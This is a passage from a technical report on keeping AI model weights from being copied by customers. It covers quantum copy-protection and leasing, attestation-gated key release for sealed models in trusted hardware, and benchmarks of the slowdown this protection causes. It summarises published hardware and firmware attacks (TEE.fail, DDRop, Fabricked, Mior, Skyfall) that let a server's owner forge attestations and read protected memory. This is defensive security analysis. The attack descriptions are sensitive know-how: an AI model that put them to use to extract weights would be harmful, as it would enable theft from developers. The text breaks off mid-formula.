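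In *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011, first presented in 2009), Aaronson asked whether a customer could receive a program as a quantum state that computes a function f on any input, without being able to turn it into two states that both compute f. The customer could still give the program away, but would then no longer have it.

Aaronson points out that quantum copy protection cannot work for a function that someone can efficiently learn from its inputs and outputs, because they can then write an ordinary program for it. This is a serious limitation for AI, since a customer who successfully distills a model gets a classical copy of its abilities without duplicating the quantum state.

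For functions that cannot be learned this way, Aaronson proved that copy protection is possible if everyone has access to an idealized quantum black box. The proof only covers attackers who try to more than double their number of programs. He also proposed two schemes that don't need the black box. They are meant to protect password checkers, which accept one secret string and reject everything else, but he could not base their security on any established assumption.

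*Secure Software Leasing* (Ananth and La Placa, 2020) pursues a weaker goal that is closer to recalling a model. The developer leases a program to the customer as a quantum state. When the lease ends, the customer returns the state, and the developer tests it with a secret key. Passing the test would be evidence that the customer kept no working copy, which a customer cannot prove by deleting an ordinary file.

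The guarantee covers only leftover copies that work with the developer's official software for running the program. Ananth and La Placa give the example of Xbox games, where a pirated copy does little harm to Microsoft if it won't run on an Xbox. This version of leasing would not be enough for a language model, because someone who steals the model can write their own software to run it.

Ananth and La Placa built a leasing scheme for a small group of functions that includes password checkers, under strong cryptographic assumptions. They also proved, under other assumptions, that some functions cannot be leased securely even though nobody can learn them from their outputs. This result also ruled out a general method for copy protection. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (2021) later showed how to lease password checkers and some similar functions without unproven assumptions.

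All of these functions return yes or no, and nearly always no, whereas a language model has to produce a useful output for almost any prompt. To run a language model as a quantum program, the customer would need a quantum computer that could preserve and process a state representing billions of weights. When Aaronson wrote, laboratories could store quantum bits for seconds or at most minutes.

Keeping the weights in an ordinary encrypted file and leasing only the decryption key as a quantum state would not stop a customer from decrypting the weights and saving a copy before returning the key. *Public Key Encryption with Secure Key Leasing* (2023) studies keys of this kind. Returning the key only prevents the customer from using it to decrypt anything new.

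## Sealed models inside trusted hardware at the customer's site

The developer of a sealed model relies on a trusted execution environment to hide the weights from the customer, who supplies the building, the electricity and often the machine. Google already sells its Gemini models in this form. On well-configured systems, the protection slows the model by a few percent, so sealing is far more practical than homomorphic encryption or obfuscation. However, the developer has to trust the chipmakers.

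### From the developer to the customer's GPU

Suppose a developer wants to deliver a model to a hospital that keeps its patient records on site. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* sets out the hardware and software for such a delivery. Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a standard that the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released in September 2026, adds details of how the key reaches the right machine. Together they give this sequence:

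1. The developer encrypts the weights and approves a software package that contains a small operating system and the inference program. It records the measurements that this package should produce.
2. The hospital starts the package as a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the hospital's own operating system never receives.
3. The GPU starts in its confidential mode, which encrypts its traffic with the processor and with other GPUs.
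4. The virtual machine requests a challenge from the key broker. The challenge is a random value that works only once. The virtual machine also creates a temporary pair of keys.
5. The processor and the GPU sign evidence about the hardware and software. This evidence is tied to the challenge and to the temporary public key.
6. The broker checks the signatures and the challenge, makes sure that nobody has revoked the hardware's certificates, and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
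7. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key under the temporary public key and sends it.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and copies them to the GPU over the encrypted link. The model can now answer prompts.

The challenge prevents the customer from reusing old evidence, such as evidence produced before they changed the software. The temporary keys protect against a customer who runs the approved software on one machine and forwards its genuine evidence on behalf of an ordinary machine. The broker would accept the evidence, but only the approved machine could decrypt the key.

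NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into each GPU at the factory. Its attestation service checks the GPU's report, along with measurements from the Intel or AMD processor, against known-good values.

In NVIDIA's design, open-source software called Confidential Containers gives each application its own small virtual machine, so applications do not share the host's operating system. Each virtual machine runs a stripped-down operating system, which leaves an attacker fewer programs to exploit.

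NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. The key that protects the processor's memory is temporary, according to Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, so a machine that restarts has to get any long-lived secret again. Revocation therefore takes effect at the next restart, unless the design also requires regular renewals.

### What the operator can still do

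The operator is whoever runs the machine, in this example the hospital's IT department. The operator fully controls the host computer but not the virtual machine inside it.

| What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copies the disk | Gets only the encrypted weights |
| Reads the virtual machine's memory from the host | Gets only encrypted data |
| Alters the inference program before it starts | The measurement changes and the broker withholds the key |
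| Switches the machine off or refuses to start it | The model stops |
| Disconnects the network | The model runs until it next needs the broker |
| Records prompts and answers | Succeeds for anything that passes through the operator's own applications |

NVIDIA says its design does not guarantee availability, since an operator can always stop a workload or refuse to run it. This hardly matters to a developer who wants to protect the weights, because a model that is switched off does not leak them. It matters more when the people who depend on the model don't run the machine themselves.

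The memory encryption stops an administrator from reading prompts in the virtual machine. But a hospital that writes the prompts and receives the answers can keep copies of both, and could use them to train an imitation of the model. The design also leaves network traffic between applications unprotected, so the applications have to encrypt prompts and answers themselves.

Sealing gives the developer some of the control it would have if it hosted the model itself. If the approved program contains a filter for harmful requests or a cap on daily use, the customer cannot remove it without changing the measurement. The customer also cannot train away the model's safeguards unless the approved program allows further training. Monitoring is harder to restore, because a customer who chose a sealed model to keep its data private is unlikely to accept a program that reports its prompts to the developer.

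### Weight Custody Manifest

OPAQUE's standard, WCM, "protects the model from the customer," Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, says in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. Most confidential-computing products instead protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine.

The manifest is a signed document that accompanies the model. It identifies the weights, lists the accepted measurements, and states what evidence the hardware must provide. Siddique explains its use in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The builder, who made the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign the manifest. Because the custodian controls access to the model key, the builder has to choose a custodian it trusts or take on the role itself.

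The broker stores the identity of the genuine manifest in advance and ignores any other. If it checked only for valid signatures, a customer could write a manifest that accepts a modified program, sign it with their own keys, and present it to the broker.

Siddique demonstrates the check with a small program. The broker first received the approved measurement and released the key. It then received a different measurement, representing altered software, and withheld the key because that measurement was not on the accepted list. Both requests used made-up evidence, and the key was a placeholder.

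WCM also covers servers that never restart. The program must renew its authorization at a preset interval. If a renewal doesn't arrive in time, the program must stop answering and wipe the model key from memory. Choosing the interval involves the same trade-off as with any lease, and the program needs a trusted clock.

The approved program, not the hardware, has to enforce the duty to stop, and the builder relies on the measurement to show that the customer has not removed that code. Wiping a key properly is also difficult. Siddique warns that a status change in a Python program does not prove that the key has left the machine's memory, since copies can remain after the program discards it. The decrypted weights are still in the GPU's memory at that point, so a careful program would erase them too.

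OPAQUE published 91 conformance checks with the standard, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 checks. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, what the program must do while it holds the key, and the records that link a modified model to its original. The reference software passes all of them.

Passing the checks shows that the software makes the right decisions for particular inputs. It does not show that a real chip protects anything, because the processor evidence comes from certificates invented for the test. The checks also skip cryptographic verification of GPU evidence and cannot establish that a machine has erased a key. Siddique calls the exercise a self-test, not an independent certification.

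According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE says it also ran the key exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real attestations. But Microsoft and Google controlled the buildings that held the AMD and Intel servers, so those runs provide little evidence of security against a customer who can open the case. Like any scheme that relies on attestation, WCM also fails if an attacker extracts a chip's signing key.

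### When the approved program can export the weights

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. If the developer approves an inference program with a command that saves the model to disk, the broker will release the key to it. The customer can then run the command and keep a plaintext copy, which defeats the scheme even though every signature is valid and every measurement matches.

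This is an easy mistake because people usually write inference software for users who already have the weights. Such a program might save a copy of the model to speed up the next start, write the contents of memory to a file after a crash, or let an administrator load extra code. These features are useful on an ordinary server, but each could release the weights of a sealed model.

A bug can have the same effect as a deliberate export command. If a specially written prompt made the program run the sender's code, the measurement would still match, because it describes the software that started. If the inference program is open source, a customer can look for such flaws on another machine, with a different model, before trying the attack on the sealed model.

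When the developer learns of a flaw in a version of the program, it can remove that version from the accepted list. The broker will then refuse the next request from that version, but this does not affect weights that a customer has already exported.

The developer therefore has to review everything that runs inside the virtual machine. The customer has reason to want the same review, because a program that can send out weights might also send out patient records. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves its models in confidential computing, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. Cohere aims to protect customers' data from Cohere itself, but auditors and attackers could also use the published code to look for ways to export weights.

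Each software update changes the software's measurement, so the developer has to review and approve the new version before customers can use it. If the developer is slow to do this, customers are left with known bugs and possibly a much slower model.

### The cost in speed

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same models with confidential computing on and off, using one machine with an Intel processor and eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so their results are independent of NVIDIA but not of the industry.

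They found that the GPU's arithmetic was hardly any slower. Most of the cost came from communication, first between the processor and the GPU. The processor submits work to the GPU in small pieces, and each submission took 15.7 microseconds with protection, compared with 3.45 without it. The difference is about 12 microseconds, which gives a simple estimate:

extra time per step ≈ number of submissions × 12 microseconds

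In one test, the small language model Qwen3.5-9B generated one token for each of eight users per step, and each step needed about 185 submissions. The formula gives an extra 2.2 milliseconds per step with protection, and the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds. An unprotected step took only 4.5 milliseconds, so protection reduced throughput (tokens per second) by about a third.

Software can avoid most of this slowdown by recording the sequence of work once and submitting it as a single unit, which NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph. In an artificial test with about 181 submissions per step, protection made the work take 2.41 times as long when it was submitted piece by piece, but only 1.04 times as long when it was submitted as a graph.

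Copying each new token back to the CPU causes another delay. An unprotected GPU starts the next step during the copy, but with protection on, standard versions of SGLang, a popular inference program, wait for the copy to finish. A software patch lets the copy run in the background again.

A model spread over several GPUs slows down further because the GPUs must encrypt the data they exchange. This encryption lowered transfer rates by about 10% in common operations, and software cannot remove the slowdown. The GPUs exchange most data while processing the prompt, so the slowdown is most noticeable when the answer is short.

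NVIDIA published its own measurements for Qwen3.5-397B on its newer B300 GPUs. The table sets them beside a selection of the B200 results.

| Source | Model and GPUs | Test | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200 | Standard SGLang, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200 | Patched SGLang, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, up to 32 requests | Under 1% |
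| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s | Patched, 1,024 in and 2,048 out, 32 requests | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched, 1,024 in and 2,048 out, 32 requests | 2.8% and 3.6% in two sessions |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7, eight B200s | Patched, 1,024 in and 256 out, 32 requests | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3.5-397B, eight B200s | Patched, about 8,000 in and 256 out, 32 requests | 8.3% |
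| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | Patched, 1,024 in and 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5-397B, B300s | Patched, 8,192 in and 1,024 out, 4 to 256 requests | 1.0–3.6% |

NVIDIA advertises performance of "up to 98%" of an unprotected system. The average loss across its 14 settings is about 4%, close to what Asad and Grunseid found for MiniMax-M2.7 with long answers.

For Qwen3.5-397B with long prompts and 32 simultaneous requests, NVIDIA reports a loss of 1.0% and Asad and Grunseid report 8.3%. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differed. NVIDIA used newer GPUs and answers four times as long, while Asad and Grunseid switched off two optimizations to isolate the effect of the patches. A customer with short answers should expect a larger loss than NVIDIA reports.

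Customers who want to train a model further under the same protection would lose more performance. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13% when training on eight GPUs at the usual 16-bit precision.

They did not measure how long attestation and startup take, but their transfer rates can be used to estimate roughly how long copying weights to the GPUs would take. The encrypted link to a GPU carried 3.5 to 10 GB a second in different tests, compared with 51.6 GB without encryption. If eight GPUs each loaded an equal share of a 1 TB model at the same time, copying would take 13 to 36 seconds instead of about 2.4, which is a minor delay for a server that seldom restarts.

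These tests measured the protection's overhead, not its strength. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the GPU's memory, but Jain and colleagues warned that NVIDIA's GPUs only restrict access to that memory without encrypting it.

### Gemini on customers' premises

In April 2025 Google announced that it would bring Gemini to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs in customers' buildings. Shirodkar (2025) says in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* that the machines would use NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, and NVIDIA's contribution to the announcement mentions confidential computing. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* later reported that the air-gapped version was generally available. Its early customers included three Singaporean government bodies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

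*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two arrangements that Google offers. In the connected one, Google manages the software on the customer's own hardware. The air-gapped one runs on hardware that Google supplies. Shirodkar says the United States government has authorized the air-gapped platform for Secret and Top Secret work.

A smaller product followed in April 2026, when Cirrascale (2026), a San Diego cloud company, announced that it would offer Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, either connected or fully air-gapped. Customers can keep the system in Cirrascale's data centers or on their own premises, according to Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026).

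The fullest public description comes from Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026). The appliance is a single Dell server with eight NVIDIA GPUs, owned by Cirrascale or the customer. Driggers calls the model "full blown Gemini", but the models named in Google's announcement that day were from its Flash line, which is built for speed and low cost.

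Driggers says the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If someone violates the rules of the confidential-computing system, the machine shuts down and records a marker. The machine then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google before anyone can use it again.

An honest customer would also lose the model in a power cut, and Driggers does not explain how an air-gapped machine would get it back. He says most customers can get a new version of Gemini by briefly connecting the appliance to Google over a private line. For those who can never connect it, Cirrascale unplugs the old server, purges it and brings another with the new version.

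VentureBeat's account mentions neither an expiring lease nor a way for Google to revoke a model remotely. Google may have such controls without advertising them, but a revocation message could not reach a machine with no network connection. An expiry date would work offline only with a clock the customer cannot tamper with. From what Driggers describes, an air-gapped copy stops working when someone cuts the power, when the machine detects tampering, or when Cirrascale takes the server away.

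If Google discovered a dangerous capability in a delivered model, it would therefore need the customer's cooperation to take the model out of use. A bank with a service contract would probably comply, but a government in a dispute with Google or the United States might refuse to return the server, and could keep using that version of Gemini for as long as the machine ran.

Some customers buy an air-gapped system to be independent of the vendor. Airtel, an Indian telecoms company, offers Google's air-gapped platform to defense and government organizations. TelecomTalk's *Airtel’s Air-Gapped Cloud Lets Organisations Run AI Without Internet Connectivity* reports that Airtel promotes "operational sovereignty", which includes running the platform independently of Google Cloud. Giving Google a remote off switch would weaken that promise.

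*Google prepara Gemini para ambientes de nuvem isolados e altamente seguros* (Fraga, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google also announced Gemini for Cloud Dedicated, its product for European clouds under local control. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a trial with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite that was designed to protect both the confidential test questions and the model's weights.

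VentureBeat writes that a customer cannot access the weights even with physical possession of Cirrascale's appliance. This is a stronger claim than NVIDIA makes for its GPUs inside the appliance, because NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks.

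## How trusted hardware fares against the person who owns it

Chipmakers developed confidential computing to protect tenants, the companies that rent servers, from the cloud operator. When a sealed model runs on a customer's premises, the customer is the operator and may want the weights. Since October 2025, researchers have shown that a server's owner can defeat Intel's and AMD's main trusted execution environments (TEEs) with equipment costing under $1,000, and sometimes with software alone.

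### The customer as the operator

A cloud tenant relies on the operator's physical security as well as on the TEE. Google's data centers have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs.

The essay distinguishes attestation from custody, or physical control of a machine. Google publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines, and anyone with a suitable processor can run it in a basement. When the essay appeared, the resulting attestation looked the same as one from a Google data center because it included no statement signed by Google of where the machine was.

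Knowing where the machine is does little to protect a sealed model if the customer is the suspected thief. A dishonest technician at a cloud company has to get equipment past the guards, attach it to a working server and remove it unnoticed, but a customer can do the same work over a weekend in their own server room, after practicing on an identical machine.

### TEE.fail and the stolen signing key

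The license server accepts an attestation because only a genuine processor should have the key that signed it. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted such keys from Intel server processors. They used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module, to record the encrypted data passing between the two.

Intel's earlier TEEs for PCs encrypted repeated data differently each time, but could protect only 512 MB of memory. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An observer can therefore recognize a repeated value without decrypting it. Chuang and colleagues used such repetitions to work out an attestation key while the processor was using it.

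The attack required control of the operating system and physical access to the server. Earlier researchers had put the cost of similar equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using second-hand instruments and simple soldering tools. The processor they attacked had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so the attack did not rely on missing patches.

With the stolen key, the researchers could sign a false attestation report for software running outside any TEE. They also presented the attestation of an NVIDIA GPU in one computer as another's, and ran GPU workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's checks. They did not have to extract a key from the GPU because NVIDIA's confidential computing uses the processor's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor, according to the researchers, as quoted by SecurityWeek.

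Researchers extracted a signing key from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The attack worked even with ciphertext hiding switched on, because that option stops the host's software from reading the encrypted memory, but an interposer reads the data from the wires.

The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory, but a customer attacking their own server would have little reason to report it.

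### DDRop and the missing updates

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) found that Intel's and AMD's server TEEs also lack freshness, a guarantee that memory contains the latest data written to it. The processor can decrypt both old and new data and cannot tell which it has read.

The interposer discards selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using the old contents as if the update had succeeded. The parts cost $159 per set for a batch of ten, excluding labor and research. Installation takes minutes, and the attacker can do the rest through software. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, the interposer runs at the memory's full speed, which makes it harder to notice.

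On Intel TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, the researchers obtained two results that matter for a sealed model:

- **Reading a protected virtual machine:** They switched a victim's virtual machine into a debugging mode and copied its memory as plaintext. They could then restore the original data, leaving the virtual machine running with an unchanged attestation.
- **Forging a measurement:** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its measurement with that of a trusted one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

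Each attempt to switch on the debugging mode had a 50% chance of working. If the attempts are independent and the owner can repeat them freely, the owner has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

Intel offers a stronger memory setting, cryptographic integrity, which stops an attacker from tampering with another party's virtual machine. But De Meulemeester and colleagues say it does not stop attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they started themselves. A customer could therefore still run altered inference software, pass attestation and receive the model key.

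The attack affects AMD less than Intel, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues interfered with protected virtual machines on both companies' processors, but forged attestations only on Intel's. They have published the circuit designs and firmware, so later attackers need not repeat the research.

### Attacks through software alone

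*FABRICKED*, by Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, describes an attack on SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. The attack requires no interposer. A security processor on the AMD chip sets up a table recording who may use each page of memory. The researchers misdirected messages inside the chip so that this setup failed but the security processor still reported success. They could then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that they confirmed the attack on Zen 5 server processors.

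AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) traces this flaw to firmware that failed to verify a lock. AMD released corrected firmware for its server processors between November 26 and December 15, 2025, about four months before it published the bulletin in April 2026. The bulletin also lists the minimum security version that each processor's attestation should show. A license server can use these numbers to refuse unpatched machines, which matters when the owner would rather not install the fix.

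AMD's severity rating covers a loss of integrity (unauthorized changes) but not a loss of confidentiality. Schlüter and colleagues report both, and the loss of confidentiality is the greater danger for sealed weights.

The fix did not stop attacks of this kind. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the same research group, presents the problem as a class of vulnerabilities in the connections between a chip's parts. One of them, *Mior* (2026), again lets the operator read protected memory and forge attestations. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that Mior is unrelated to the Fabricked fix and that its memory attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested it on only one processor, an EPYC 9135. They needed control of the hypervisor, the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and a plug-in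 device such as a graphics card, all of which a server's owner can arrange.

*SKYFALL* describes a different flaw, in which AMD processors leave traces of protected data in a small, fast internal memory. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key, which is about as short as the key that unlocks a sealed model, from a test virtual machine. They had altered the machine to pause at a convenient moment, but they say a real attacker could reach the same point by running it step by step.

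AMD lists August 2026 fixes for parts of both Skyfall and Mior. According to The Hacker News, AMD planned to send server makers further firmware for Skyfall in November and for Mior in December.

| Attack | Missing protection | Access needed | What researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Encryption that disguises repeated data | Control of the operating system and physical access, with under $1,000 of equipment | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from AMD virtual machines |
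| DDRop | Proof that memory is up to date | Control of the server's software and brief physical access, with $159 of parts | Plaintext memory and forged attestations on Intel TDX |
| Fabricked | A check on routing inside the chip | Administrative control of the server | Access to protected memory and forged attestations on AMD |
| Mior | Reliable setup of the memory-protection table | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, plus a plug-in device | Access to protected memory and forged attestations on AMD |
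| Skyfall | Full removal of protected data from the processor's cache | Control of the hypervisor | Secrets from AMD virtual machines |

### The right software in the wrong building

A genuine attestation can still come from the wrong machine. Two machines running the same approved package can produce identical measurements. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes a diversion attack, in which an attacker silently redirects a connection from one such machine to the other.

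Suppose a developer agrees to deliver a model to a guarded data center, but an attacker diverts the connection to a laboratory running the same package. The temporary key in the sealed-delivery protocol ensures that only the attested TEE can open the model key, but not that this TEE is in the guarded building. The weights then reach a genuine TEE to which the attacker can attach an interposer.

*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) examines a related problem with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. A valid server identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints. The paper proposes TLSLatch, which ties the attestation to each new connection and checks the server's identity separately. It reports a test of TLSLatch on a virtual machine protected by a Hygon processor, with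 no changes to the applications that used it.

Tying the evidence to the connection still doesn't establish who owns the building, so *TEE Anchor* adds proof that the machine belongs to a trusted organization. Under its assumptions, diverting the connection is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that an attacker can physically reach, but a customer who owns the approved machine already has physical access without diverting anything.

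### From a false attestation to a copied model

If a license server accepts a forged attestation, it sends the model key to an unprotected machine, where a dishonest customer can decrypt and save the weights.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a demonstration of this kind of failure, the 2025 WireTap attack on Intel's SGX. Researchers used a forged attestation to join a test version of Secret Network, a blockchain system, and received the seed from which the network derives its secrets. A license server that accepts attestations from unknown machines would have the same weakness.

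Hardware makers can revoke a compromised processor's certificate, and a license server that checks for revocation will then refuse that processor's requests. But someone first has to discover which processor is compromised. Each SGX processor has its own attestation key, but a verifier cannot tell whether a report came from a stolen key (Keysight, 2025). An attacker with one stolen key can therefore pass off any number of unprotected machines as genuine until the maker revokes the certificate.

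The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only registered processors. Someone who bought a second-hand server and extracted its key could not use that key to obtain the model. But a hospital attacking its own registered server would still pass the check.

Even a revocation the next morning could be too late, because the customer could have copied the weights overnight. DDRop makes detection even harder, because the genuine processor signs the false report and the attacker doesn't have to steal or share its key.

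### Why the chipmakers call these attacks out of scope

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fixes for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel also said physical attacks were out of scope. Both companies gave a similar reply to DDRop, according to SC Media.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that confidential computing is meant to protect data from the cloud provider, whose staff can reach the machines. They add that someone could plant an interposer while a server is in transit, or law enforcement could compel an operator to give access.

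The chipmakers can answer that data centers limit physical access in ways a processor cannot. That argument is reasonable for a tenant who trusts the operator's guards but not every administrator. It does not help a developer whose sealed model sits in the customer's building, because the developer would be relying on protection that the chipmakers explicitly decline to promise.

Their threat model does cover a hostile hypervisor. The Mior researchers note that AMD also tells users not to trust the BIOS, so their attack falls within AMD's stated scope, and AMD is fixing it. AMD sometimes patches attacks outside that scope too. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that it considered out of scope but patched as an extra precaution.

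TEE.fail is harder to patch because the weakness lies in the memory-encryption hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel said it could not change this part of current processors with a microcode update, which corrects a processor's low-level instructions. SC Media says a simple software patch is not feasible for DDRop either.

### What a developer can require

A developer can refuse to release a key until the customer has installed the latest security firmware. This works against a known flaw such as Fabricked, provided that the attestation reports the version correctly. But honest customers have to get the update from their server's manufacturer, and they cannot renew their leases if the developer raises the minimum version before the manufacturer releases the update.

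To defend against physical attacks, a developer could require Intel's cryptographic-integrity setting. This would block the published method of reading a victim's memory on TDX, but not the forged measurement. Software changes could also make the TEE.fail attack harder, although The Hacker News reports that they would probably be expensive.

Better protection would require memory encryption that varies its output and detects stale data. Chuang and colleagues say researchers have yet to find a way to do this for very large memories. Customers would also have to replace their processors to benefit.

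Chips can also be built to detect tampering. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes processors with a layer of sensors bonded to the back that stops the chip from starting if someone attacks or removes the layer. AMD does not expect to have samples until the second half of 2027. The chips belong to its Versal line for defense, networking and industrial equipment, not its EPYC line for servers.

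AMD itself warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. Sensors on the back of a chip might also miss an interposer, which sits between the processor and the memory. A sealed enclosure around the whole server would address this problem more directly if opening it erased the keys before anyone could reach the memory. The developer would then need a repair procedure, since an honest customer may have to replace a faulty memory module.

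A developer can also require that the hardware be kept at a guarded site. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adding checks on a server's location or accepting only processors known to be in secure places. Intel has published a specification called Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Intel had not released the tools for it when the essay appeared.

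Under this scheme, a factory reset would give the processor a new identity and invalidate the old endorsement, so forged reports using the old identity would fail. This would help an honest operator recover after an outsider stole a key, but a dishonest owner could attack the same processor again after the reset.

An endorsement also proves only who controls the machine. If the developer is worried about the hospital, proof that the hospital controls the machine is no reassurance. The developer could instead require that the server be kept in an independent data center. The hospital would still have a dedicated machine but would lose physical control of it, along with some of the independence that made an on-site model attractive.

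### Which adversaries the hardware stops

The results affect the four kinds of recipient differently. A determined individual's chances depend mainly on whether they can reach an approved server, so the table lists insiders and outsiders separately.

| Recipient or attacker | What sealing can achieve |
|---|---|
| Honest recipient | Adds little |
| Careless holder | Keeps the weights encrypted on lost disks and in old backups |
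| Determined outsider | Works well if the license server accepts only registered processors in places the outsider cannot reach |
| Determined insider with access to the server | Raises the skill needed, but published attacks require only modest equipment |
| State | Cannot be relied on without strong physical security and control over the supply chain |

The chance of an insider attack depends on more than the cost of parts, because taking over a server's operating system and installing an interposer requires considerable technical skill and risks discovery by colleagues. A hospital with several administrators and locked server rooms can make this difficult for one employee, but these measures give the developer less assurance if the hospital's own management decides to carry out the attack.

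An outsider's chances of extracting the weights depend on how widely the developer offers the model. If anyone with a genuine TEE can request a key, an outsider can buy a server and attack it at home. The developer can prevent this by giving keys only to the registered processors of a few vetted customers, so the same hardware protects a restricted model much better than one intended for public download.

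States can combine physical access with legal powers. The Ritual engineer speculates that a government could order a chipmaker to disclose processor keys it retained from manufacturing. A state could also intercept a server and tamper with it before it reaches an honest customer.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes putting models in purpose-built facilities that meet Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels, to protect them against the most advanced state attackers. The design divides the computer system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the designs of the most important components behave as specified.

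RAND's proposed facilities would leave out unnecessary features, run software fixed in advance, and limit network connections and physical access. These restrictions make the facilities unsuitable for most ordinary uses, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says developers could build them with proven technology but still need to begin detailed design and prototyping.

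RAND's design assumes that someone trustworthy controls the building. A developer could run the facility itself or entrust it to a government that also wanted to protect the weights. If that government later wanted to extract the weights, it would already control the people who decide who can enter.

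## Weights tied to one phone, chip or device

Developers can't ask everyone who owns a phone or laptop to keep it in a guarded building, as they could ask a hospital to do with its server. Designers instead try to make the weights usable on only one chip. More ambitious proposals call for building the weights into the chip's circuits, or for making chips that run only licensed models.

### A key that belongs to one chip

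A device-bound key is meant never to leave its chip. In the simplest method, the manufacturer burns the key into the chip's fuses, tiny links that an electric current can change only once. Ordinary software cannot read the fuses and can use the key only through a protected part of the chip.

A chip can also derive a key from its own physical quirks, using what engineers call a physically unclonable function (PUF). When a memory cell powers up, tiny differences between its transistors push it toward 0 or 1. Thousands of cells together produce a pattern that differs from chip to chip but stays nearly the same each time a given chip starts. A few cells change between starts, so the chip uses error-correcting data to get the same key every time. The key disappears when the power goes off, so someone who opens a switched-off chip won't find it.

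*Tessera*, a design for phones and similar devices, uses a fused key. The developer encrypts the model key and a hash identifying the approved app with the device's public key. A protected part of the chip decrypts them, checks which app is requesting the model, and passes the model key straight to the decryption circuit.

The developer also has to check the manufacturer's certificate for the device's public key. Otherwise, a thief could create a key pair on a PC, present the public key as a phone's, and use the private key to unwrap the model key.

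A customer who replaces their phone needs a new package, which gives the developer a chance to refuse.

### Decrypting inside the accelerator

In many phones, the main processor and the AI accelerator share the same memory, so anyone who controls the operating system can read plaintext weights there. Tessera keeps the weights encrypted in shared memory and puts a decryption circuit on the path to the accelerator. The circuit decrypts 64 bytes at a time and writes them to a small memory inside the accelerator:

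M<sub>a</sub> = C<sub>a</sub> ⊕ K(k, n, a)

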